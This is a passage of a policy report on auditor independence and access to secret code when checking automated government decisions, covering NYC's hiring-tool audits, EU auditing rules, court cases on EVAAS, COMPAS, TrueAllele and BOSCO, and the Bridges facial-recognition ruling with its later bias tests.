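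The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no pass mark. An auditor can do this without AI, so there is little danger of two models misreading the same document. The auditor's independence matters more for the choice of data than for the arithmetic, since a tool may look fair on one employer's applicants and unfair on another's.

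The department's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or a material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, because employers and vendors may pay for audits of their own tools.

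The word "using" makes this exclusion go further than any other rule discussed here. An audit firm that screened its own job applicants with a tool would arguably be unable to audit it, even if the firm had bought the tool at the normal price. But the exclusion applies to the hiring tool itself, so the firm could probably still audit another vendor's tool, even if both run on the same base model.

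The city's more basic problem was enforcement. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

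The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), suggests why. The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. An inspector who starts from employers' disclosures will find faults in them but miss employers who disclosed nothing. The second check worked without a different kind of software, because a different institution with no stake in the first result reviewed the same companies. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

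The state's auditors found a related weakness in how New York City oversees its own AI. In September 2026 they criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may show that agencies are reporting more of their tools, or only that they are using more, and the list could still be incomplete. Even the strictest test of independence doesn't help with an undeclared tool, because no auditor gets to see it.

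### Auditors of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. The company must give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions, which is more than most auditors of AI can demand.

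Article 37 of the Act sets three limits on the audit firm. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. Its fee may not depend on the audit's result.

These limits are stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in some ways and weaker in others. Barring related services before and after the audit makes it harder to reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract the following month. The ten-year limit applies to the whole firm, so the next firm may bring different methods and software. The limits are weaker in that the audit firm can still sell the platform unrelated services, even during the audit, if they create no conflict of interest.

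A platform may also be the auditor's supplier. Google, for example, runs a search engine that the Act covers and also makes the Gemini models, which an audit firm might use to read Google's internal documents on the search engine's risks. The Act's specific limits concern services that the auditor sells to the platform, not those it buys. The general requirement that the auditor be independent and free of conflicts of interest might still apply, particularly if the firm could not easily do its work without Gemini. But a regulator would have to argue that it does, since the Act does not mention the auditor's tools.

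### Who certifies high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on "notified bodies", organisations that a national authority has approved to assess AI systems before they go on the market. Under Article 31, such a body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do consultancy or anything else that might conflict with their independent judgment.

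The Act allows an assessor, called a notified body, to use a high-risk system it has assessed if the system is "necessary for the operations" of the body. The drafters presumably had in mind something like an office building's security system, and did not want its use to disqualify an assessor. Read literally, though, the exception would also let the body use such a system in its assessment work.

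The rule on economic interests supports a better argument. A company that makes a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act, and therefore an "operator". If it earns a fee each time a high-risk product uses its model, it arguably has an economic interest in that product. A notified body that could not work without the same company's model would then have to explain how it was independent of that company. This reading is plausible, but the drafters were probably thinking of importers and distributors, and an ordinary software licence may not make a body dependent.

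For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, the provider assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, without a notified body. If the labour department in the running example were in Europe, the firm that makes ClaimSort would certify its own product.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception among these listed uses. Their providers must use outside assessment unless they have fully applied recognised technical standards, in which case it is optional. When a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities goes through outside assessment, the provider cannot choose a private assessor. The notified body must be the national data protection authority or another public authority that meets similar conditions of independence. For systems used by the EU's own institutions, the notified body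 is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

This arrangement removes the provider's power to choose its examiner. It also lets the assessor obtain the training data and, if other means have proved insufficient, the trained model and its parameters. But the authority that certifies the system also supervises it once the police are using it. If a fault comes to light, the authority will have to decide whether it should have spotted the fault before certification, which an accountant would call a self-review threat. Having one department certify and another supervise would reduce the threat, but both departments would need some of the same expertise.

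None of this is compulsory yet for the systems concerned. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits and police biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

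### Certifying how an organisation manages AI

An organisation can also volunteer for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI. Its topics include who is responsible for each system, how the organisation assesses risks and whether it reviews its procedures. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

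ISO/IEC 42006 builds its independence rules on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Under that standard, a certifier may not sell advice on setting up a management system or carry out internal audits for the organisations it certifies. Staff who have advised an organisation on its management system must wait two years before helping to audit it. The certifier must also keep looking for other threats to its impartiality, which could include dependence on a supplier.

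These rules are sensible for a certificate that covers an organisation's procedures, but the certifier does not test whether a particular model gives right answers. A labour department could therefore hold a valid certificate from a scrupulously independent certifier while ClaimSort continued to misread payslips. The certifier might find that the department has no procedure for telling its auditor which base model it uses, but only if that procedure was on the list to be checked.

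### The missing rule on shared models

The rules differ considerably in which ties they forbid, but none expressly bars an auditor from using the same base model or vendor as the organisation it audits.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Main ties they forbid | Same model or vendor on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Accounting firms that audit US listed companies | Selling the client the listed services; the same lead partner for more than five years | Allowed, unless the audit firm supplied the client's system |
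| International accountants' code | Accountants and audit firms | Acting as the client's management; for public interest entities, services or technology that might make the firm review its own work | Generally allowed if an unrelated company supplies both |
| Local Law 144 | Auditors of hiring tools in New York City | Using, developing or distributing the tool; a job with the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either | Using the same tool is arguably barred; sharing a base model is not |
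| Digital Services Act | Auditors of the largest platforms and search engines in the EU | Related services within 12 months before or after; more than ten years in a row; fees that depend on the result | No specific rule |
| AI Act | Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI in the EU | Ties to the provider, its competitors or others with an economic interest; consultancy | No ban; a body may use an assessed system that it needs for its operations |
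| ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Management-system consultancy; internal audits for certified clients | No specific rule |

A ban would be easy to add, but the accountants' experience suggests that it would leave auditors with few suppliers to choose from. Suppose five companies make the leading models, and a large department uses models from four of them in different offices. A ban would limit its auditor to the fifth company, which might have the weakest model or the highest price. If the department then signed a contract with that company too, it would, perhaps unintentionally, bar its auditor from using any leading model. A narrower ban would apply only when the system under audit and the audit tool use models from the same company. The auditor of ClaimSort could then choose from four suppliers, though it would need a different tool for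 some of its other audits.

Some large companies kept one of the Big Four accounting firms free of other work so that they would always have an independent auditor available. A government could similarly reserve one good model for its auditors and keep it out of its agencies' decision systems. The agencies might object to losing the model, and its maker might object to losing sales to the agencies, a larger customer than the auditors. The auditors would still have to test the reserved model for errors it shares with the agencies' systems.

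## Houston's teacher scores and later rulings on secret code

Even an auditor with a good model of its own must be able to redo the agency's decision, and a vendor may own what the auditor needs to do that. Companies commonly treat source code, the human-written instructions that make up a program, as a trade secret. Most of the people who have fought this secrecy in court are individuals, such as teachers, criminal defendants and a customer refused a phone contract. Like an auditor, the courts in these cases faced the problem of checking a result without seeing how the vendor produced it. However, none of the cases was a dispute between two government AI systems, and most of the software was simpler than a language model.

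### How a score could cost a Houston teacher a job

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared how much a teacher's students had improved on standardised tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course, according to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), an opinion by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in a lawsuit by the teachers' union and nine teachers.

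The index was this difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the result. An index of 2 or more put a teacher "well above" average, and one under −2 meant "well below", with three bands in between. Suppose a teacher's students improved by 3.00 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5. The index is −3.00/1.5 = −2.00, which falls in the band "below". If one wrongly entered test result widens the gap to 3.03 points, the index becomes −2.02 and the teacher drops to "well below".

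In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its "ineffective" teachers, whom it identified by their scores, and judged principals partly on progress toward that goal. Between 20 and 25 percent of these teachers left in each of three school years. The district said it had never dismissed anyone on scores alone, but the court pointed to letters sent to four teachers. The letters told them that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for lack of student progress, as reflected in the scores.

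### Why nobody in Houston could recompute a score

SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and had not hired anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, which was not enough to repeat the calculation. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

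The scores also depended on one another. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would mean paying for it again and might change everyone else's result. To check a single EVAAS score, a teacher or an auditor would have needed the vendor's program and the data behind all the scores. By contrast, an auditor may need only one claimant's file and the rules to re-perform a decision on unemployment benefit.

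### What the judge decided

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and many public teachers' contracts count as property. Due process includes a fair chance to show that the evidence is wrong. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge, relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so the samples could not be retested, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because another laboratory can retest a urine sample, whereas nobody outside SAS could verify a score.

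The district objected that due process does not entitle teachers to a company's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but reasoned that those secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Under this remedy, the agency that chose the product bears the consequences of its secrecy, but the code remains undisclosed.

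Smith rejected the union's other claims. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the district could rationally rate teachers by a poor measure. The rules were not too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The claim of unequal treatment also failed. Smith separated two meanings of accuracy: whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own method, and whether that method measured good teaching. The surviving claim concerned only the first.

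The ruling carries limited weight. Smith denied the district's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the due process claim. That let the teachers take the claim to trial but did not finally decide whether the district had broken the law. The two sides settled in October 2017, before any trial. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, an announcement by the national union, AFT. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported. No appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning. A federal trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, though they can adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive.

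### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) had reached a different result in a criminal case. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a report that rated him high-risk. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The company would not disclose how it calculated the scores, and the program's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). All seven justices nonetheless found no violation of due process.

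The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, which were his criminal record and his own answers to questions, even if he could not check the formula. They ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that include a score must carry five written warnings, including one about the formula's secrecy. The court also noted that Wisconsin had not tested the program on its own population, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

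Warnings are a weak substitute for a check, because a judge who reads that nobody outside the company knows how it calculates a score still cannot tell whether a particular score is wrong, or by how much. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, thought a high score would still make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence, whatever the instructions said.

Smith cited Loomis in a footnote and described the score in that case as a non-determinative factor. The distinction makes some legal sense, since Houston had written its scores into its grounds for dismissal. Still, the two rulings together give a teacher who could lose a job a better argument against a secret score than they give a defendant who could go to prison.

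### Access to DNA software in New Jersey

Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. They recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. Some of the DNA samples were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

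TrueAllele does probabilistic genotyping, which means that it works out statistically which people's DNA could explain a mixed sample. The result is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. A ratio of 1/1,000 supports the opposite conclusion just as strongly.

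Before a judge could admit this new kind of evidence, the state had to show at a hearing that scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted the method. The defence asked for the source code so that its expert could test whether the program did what its inventor, Mark Perlin, claimed. Cybergenetics offered an inspection in which the expert would have to take notes by hand on about 170,000 lines of code, under supervision, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach of the terms. Perlin estimated that reading the code would take about eight and a half years. The trial judge refused to order Cybergenetics to offer more.

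The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It ordered the trial judge to give the defence the source code and records of bugs, tests and changes, under a protective order forbidding the recipients to pass the material on. The court limited this right to cases where the software is novel and of this type, and the defendant can show a specific need for the code.

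The state had relied on 36 validation studies, in which laboratories ran TrueAllele on DNA samples to test its performance. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. The court accepted that developers should test their own products, but held that this could not replace independent evaluation. It noted that police laboratories, which took part in some of the studies, also have an interest in keeping the software in use. None of the studies examined whether the code carried out the published method correctly.

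The judges also argued that a colleague who reviews code may overlook what its writer overlooked, which could happen even if everyone involved were disinterested. They quoted a law review article in which computer scientists and lawyers warned that programmers with similar training "tend to make the same mistakes". Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with students had shown the same tendency.

Eighteen courts had already refused to order access to TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges found that many had followed a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which cited two published studies without mentioning that Perlin was an author of both. The eighteen rulings therefore represented far fewer than eighteen independent judgments, much as Kohli's nine AI judges had amounted to about two independent votes.

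The court had mixed evidence that reading code finds errors. Its best example was a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. Outsiders who obtained the code found that the program left some DNA locations out of the calculation without notifying the user, which the validation studies had not revealed. The city gave up the program. The other example was STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The court credited a code review with finding STRmix's faults in one passage, but later acknowledged that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) replied that laboratory analysts had discovered the errors in ordinary use and that the effects were minor. Code review and testing evidently catch different mistakes, so an auditor would want both.

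The defence can still lose after getting access to the code. Lemieux (2025), a New Jersey trial judge, refused in March 2025 to exclude STRmix evidence in another murder case, although the defence had obtained a review of the code. The defence argued that its review had been limited and that no defendant could reproduce the independent verification that engineers do while building critical software.

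### One DNA sample and two vendors' programs

In a California drug case, Cybergenetics analysed DNA from two drug packages at the defendant's request. Each package carried a mixture from two people. One package also had a STRmix result, and *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares the two programs' results.

| Program | How much more probable the data are if the defendant did not contribute |
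|---|---|
| STRmix | 24 times |
| TrueAllele | 1.2 million to 16.7 million times, depending on the reference population |

Both results favour the defendant. Changing the reference population, the group from which the hypothetical other contributor comes, moved TrueAllele's figure by a factor of about 14. The programs' figures differed from each other by much more, a factor of between 50,000 and about 700,000.

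A gap this size can change what a court concludes. Suppose the other evidence makes it ten times more likely than not that the defendant's DNA is on the package. STRmix's result changes those odds to 10 to 24, a probability of about 29 percent, so he could easily have handled it. TrueAllele's lower figure changes them to 10 to 1.2 million, or about 1 in 120,000, which practically rules him out.

A laboratory can test a DNA program on mixtures it has made from known contributors, to see whether the results favour the right people and how often they implicate the wrong person. But as the New Jersey court explained, the size of a likelihood ratio cannot be checked against a true value, as a breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood test. Running the same vendor's program again does not show whether the size is right, because the second run uses the same assumptions and will probably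 produce a similar figure. Someone who had seen only TrueAllele's figure in the millions would have had no reason to suspect that another widely used program would produce 24.

Thompson examined the result at each DNA location and traced the difference to modelling choices, the threshold below which an analysis ignores a faint signal, estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and an ad hoc procedure in TrueAllele. The disagreement helped him find choices that strongly affected each program's answer, but it did not show which program was closer to the truth. To determine that, he recommended more validation on samples that closely resemble those in real cases.

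Both vendors' sides objected to Thompson's article. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, co-wrote *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that the two programs had received different inputs and that their outputs move closer together when the inputs are more alike. Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023) said STRmix had found less because it used only about 10 percent of the data. The company also said the prosecutor had hired Thompson to keep the favourable result out of court. The prosecutor eventually dropped the more serious possession charge, and the defendant pleaded guilty under an agreement.

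These objections explain much of the gap, but a problem remains. Choosing which data to use is part of the analysis, and a court that sees only one report cannot tell how much the result depends on that choice. One case is also weak evidence of how often the programs disagree. Jenkins, of Virginia's state forensic laboratory, gave both programs 48 mock samples. The programs reached the same broad conclusion (for, against or inconclusive) in about 91 percent of comparisons, so the choice of vendor would have changed the conclusion in roughly one in eleven.

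The comparison worked because the two companies had made their choices separately. If ClaimSort and AuditLens run on the same base model, their agreement on a payslip is more like running TrueAllele twice than like checking its result with STRmix.

### A federal appeals court sides with the vendor

In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted TrueAllele evidence without access to the program's code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his DNA being on it. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for the court that federal law requires a method to be testable, and that a program can be tested without reading its code. The defence could have run TrueAllele on a computer the government offered, using the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others.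 The defence also had a description of the algorithm and a log of code changes. Auditors of AI models often have similar query-only access, but with poorer records.

The New Jersey and federal courts differed over most of the evidence. By the time of Anderson's hearing there were 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped to write seven of those. Bove thought Perlin's authorship mattered little because the peer reviewers were anonymous and independent. The New Jersey court had the better argument here, since peer reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning the software. Bove also held that the method needed acceptance only among specialists in forensic DNA, whereas the New Jersey court had included computer scientists.

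But Bove had a good answer to the claim that only the code would be enough. Brann (2023) records in *United States v. Anderson* that Anderson's defence called Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews, two computing experts who had also argued for access in Pickett's case. One of the defence experts had been allowed to examine TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, yet identified no specific fault in it at Anderson's hearing. The defence also did not run the tests available to it.

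The court was also impressed that Cybergenetics had run five unaffiliated programs on the same data. Bove wrote that each produced a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin published the figures in a column, Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*:

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD, version 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
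| likeLTD, version 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All six connect Anderson to the gun, which is decent evidence that he touched it. But the highest figure is about ten billion times the lowest, and the two versions of likeLTD alone differ by a factor of about 1.5 billion. Perlin calls the two programs that gave trillions the most powerful, and their figures are close to TrueAllele's. The comparison would have been more convincing if someone other than the vendor had chosen and run the programs.

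Anderson had pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed any of this. The decision governs federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. It does not overrule Pickett, which concerns what a defendant can obtain under New Jersey state law.

### Two European rulings in 2025

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went further than any of the American courts. The case concerned BOSCO, government software that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, had compared documents about the software with the law and concluded that BOSCO refused some people who were entitled to the discount. Civio requested the source code under the freedom of information law. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed.

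The Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. It weighed intellectual property against the public's right to know how the state makes decisions, and noted that the state had made BOSCO for its own use, with no commercial market to protect. It also reasoned that outside scrutiny of code can make software safer. Civio did not have to be an applicant or show that a decision had harmed it, so the ruling is useful to anyone who wants to check a whole system rather than one case. But its reasoning applies less strongly to a product like EVAAS, where a private company owns the code and the agency may not have a copy.

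In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice addressed private trade secrets in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Sending only a complicated formula is not enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might help.

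If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot replace that decision with a rule that always protects the secret. The case concerned a private company, but the right to an explanation also applies when a public body makes a fully automated decision about someone.

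### Who gains access, and whether code is enough

| Ruling | Who gains access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis, 2016 | Nobody; judges receive warnings | Nothing new |
| Houston, 2017 | Nobody | Nothing, though the settlement stopped dismissals on scores that teachers could not test |
| Pickett, 2021 | The defence and its expert, in confidence | Source code and development records |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | The person affected; a court or regulator if the company claims secrecy | An explanation; the information claimed as secret |
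| BOSCO, 2025 | Civio, using a right that belongs to the public | Source code |
| Anderson, 2026 | The defence and its experts | The working program, test data and a log of changes, but not the code |

No audit office appears in the table. An audit office could make a request like Civio's if its own powers fell short, but most of these rights would not apply to it because it is not a defendant or a refused customer. The Austrian case is the most useful model for the kind of access law that GAO lacks, because a public authority sees the secret even when the person affected does not. An agency's contract for a system that makes serious decisions should also let the auditor rerun those decisions. Whether the agency itself must test the system is a separate legal question.

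An auditor would also learn less from ClaimSort's source code than from BOSCO's. BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer can find the line that refuses a widow's application. In a product built on a language model, the code mostly passes documents to the model along with standing instructions. Those instructions are worth reading, because an error in them is as easy to see as an error in a rule. But when the model misreads a payslip, the error occurs in its weights, which nobody can read line by line. For that part, Bove's emphasis on running the program suits AI better than Pickett's emphasis on reading it, as long as the auditor can run the exact version that made the decision. An auditor given only a description of the method and a newer version of the product could do little more to check the decision than Houston's teachers could do to check their scores.

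## The Bridges ruling: police must verify a vendor's system

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a British police force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the vendor's assurances were not enough. The force used the software with cameras that scan passers-by for people on a list. Houston's school district, by comparison, admitted that it had never verified the scores it bought from SAS.

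### The cameras in Cardiff

South Wales Police used AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The system ran on NeoFace Watch, software the force licensed from NEC. The Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) explains how it worked. Officers compiled a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people and mainly from custody photographs. Cameras on a van or pole then filmed the street. The software picked out each face, turned its features into numbers, and scored their similarity to the faces on the watchlist. If the score passed a threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The manufacturer generally suggests the threshold, but the police can change it. Lowering it catches more people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts.

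Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and he argued that the police had scanned his face unlawfully. A lower court dismissed his claim, and he appealed on five grounds.

| Ground of appeal | Result | The judges' reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the cameras had no adequate basis in law | Succeeded | Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras |
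| The intrusion on privacy was disproportionate | Failed | The effect on Bridges was negligible, and it did not become weightier because others were affected too |
| The data protection assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | The force wrote it on the assumption that it was not infringing privacy rights |
| The lower court should have ruled on the force's policy document for sensitive data | Failed | Both deployments took place before the law requiring such a document |
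| The force breached its equality duty | Succeeded | It had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased |

### What the equality duty required

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This public sector equality duty grew out of the 1999 report of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London, and the police's handling of it. An authority cannot delegate the duty, must keep meeting it for as long as a policy lasts, and must obtain relevant information it lacks. Because the duty concerns process, an authority can breach it even if nobody suffers discrimination.

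The lower court had found no breach because there was no firm evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased. The appeal judges thought this put "the cart before the horse", since the duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking such evidence.

The police pointed out that an officer reviews every alert. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the review did not show the force whether its software was biased.

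A constable, Dominic Edgell, had gone through 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5 percent concerned white people. But he could not know how many people from each group had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system deletes their data. If 99.5 percent of the passers-by had been white, the other 0.5 percent would have received 1.5 percent of the false alerts, three times their share. Deleting the data protects privacy, but it also prevents a force from using its ordinary deployments to measure bias.

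Paul Roberts, NEC's head of facial recognition products, gave evidence that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that these details were not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They noted that the police had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit and had never tried to establish, "either directly or by way of independent verification", whether the software had an unacceptable bias. They wrote that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but that it did not enable the police to meet their own duty.

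The Houston ruling was about whether teachers could check their own scores, whereas the Bridges ruling required the South Wales force to check the vendor's system, even if nobody had complained of a wrong result.

### How far the ruling goes

The Court of Appeal acknowledged that the duty "does not require the impossible". It did not prescribe a particular test or find that the software was biased. The remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The ruling interprets a British statute, so it places no duty on agencies elsewhere.

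Even in Britain, the duty is narrower than a general duty to verify software. If the labour department in our example were British, it would have to take reasonable steps to find out whether ClaimSort wrongly refuses more women than men. The duty would not cover a tendency to misread payslips that harmed every group equally, however many claims it affected.

### Known faces in the crowd

In August 2021 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) money to test facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, ran the tests for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory got round the problem that Constable Edgell could not solve by sending people whose identities it knew past the cameras.

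It recruited 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies, along with some police cadets. They walked past the cameras repeatedly at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and had their barcoded badges scanned at the end of each walk. Staff later replayed the video through version 4 of NeoFace. To count correct matches, they put the participants' photographs on the watchlist. To count false matches, they used about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

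| Threshold | Walks with a correct match | Walks with a false match | People falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

Real watchlists are much shorter, so false matches are rarer. For a list of 10,000 at NEC's default threshold of 0.60, Mansfield estimated about one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by. That estimate used adjusted face-detection settings, which also raised the rate of correct matches to 89 percent. At the lowest thresholds, false matches disproportionately affected Black people, so Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible.

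The laboratory could measure bias without seeing NEC's training data because it compared each match with a person it had recruited. An audit office's test files with known answers work in the same way. The laboratory still relied on others. The Home Office paid, the Met supplied the server, software licence and custody photographs, and NEC wrote a program, to the laboratory's specification, that automated a separate test on still photographs. But the laboratory kept its own record of who had walked past the cameras, so it could check the results without relying on NEC.

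### Objections to the sample and the settings

Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, said the tests confirmed significant race and sex biases that the police could mitigate only through their choice of settings. The results support the claim about race at low thresholds, but not the claim about sex, since the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men even at a threshold of 0.56. The point about settings is sound, because the finding that the system is fair holds only while the police keep the threshold high.

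Mansfield counted the system as "equitable" whenever the differences between groups were not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet in a small test than in a large one. At a threshold of 0.60, all six people whom the software falsely matched were Asian or Black, although white participants made 45 percent of the walks. Six people are too few to show whether the software is biased. With the adjusted settings, the software recognised Black women on 83 percent of their walks and other participants on 90 percent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05).

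Mansfield acknowledges other limits. The comparison by ethnicity left out people of mixed and other backgrounds. The participants' photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. No police officer reviewed the matches. NEC releases a new version of its algorithm about once a year, according to Roberts's evidence in Bridges, and the equality duty is continuing, so a force cannot rely indefinitely on a test of version 4.

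### Larger differences in the national database

British police also search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, to identify people in CCTV, phone or doorbell footage. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month with software from another company, Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* reported the results in December 2025.

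The laboratory reused photographs of 401 of its earlier participants and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. When a participant's own photograph was in the database, the software almost always ranked it first, in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When it was not, any result above the threshold was a false match. The rates of false matches differed greatly between groups:

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
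|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

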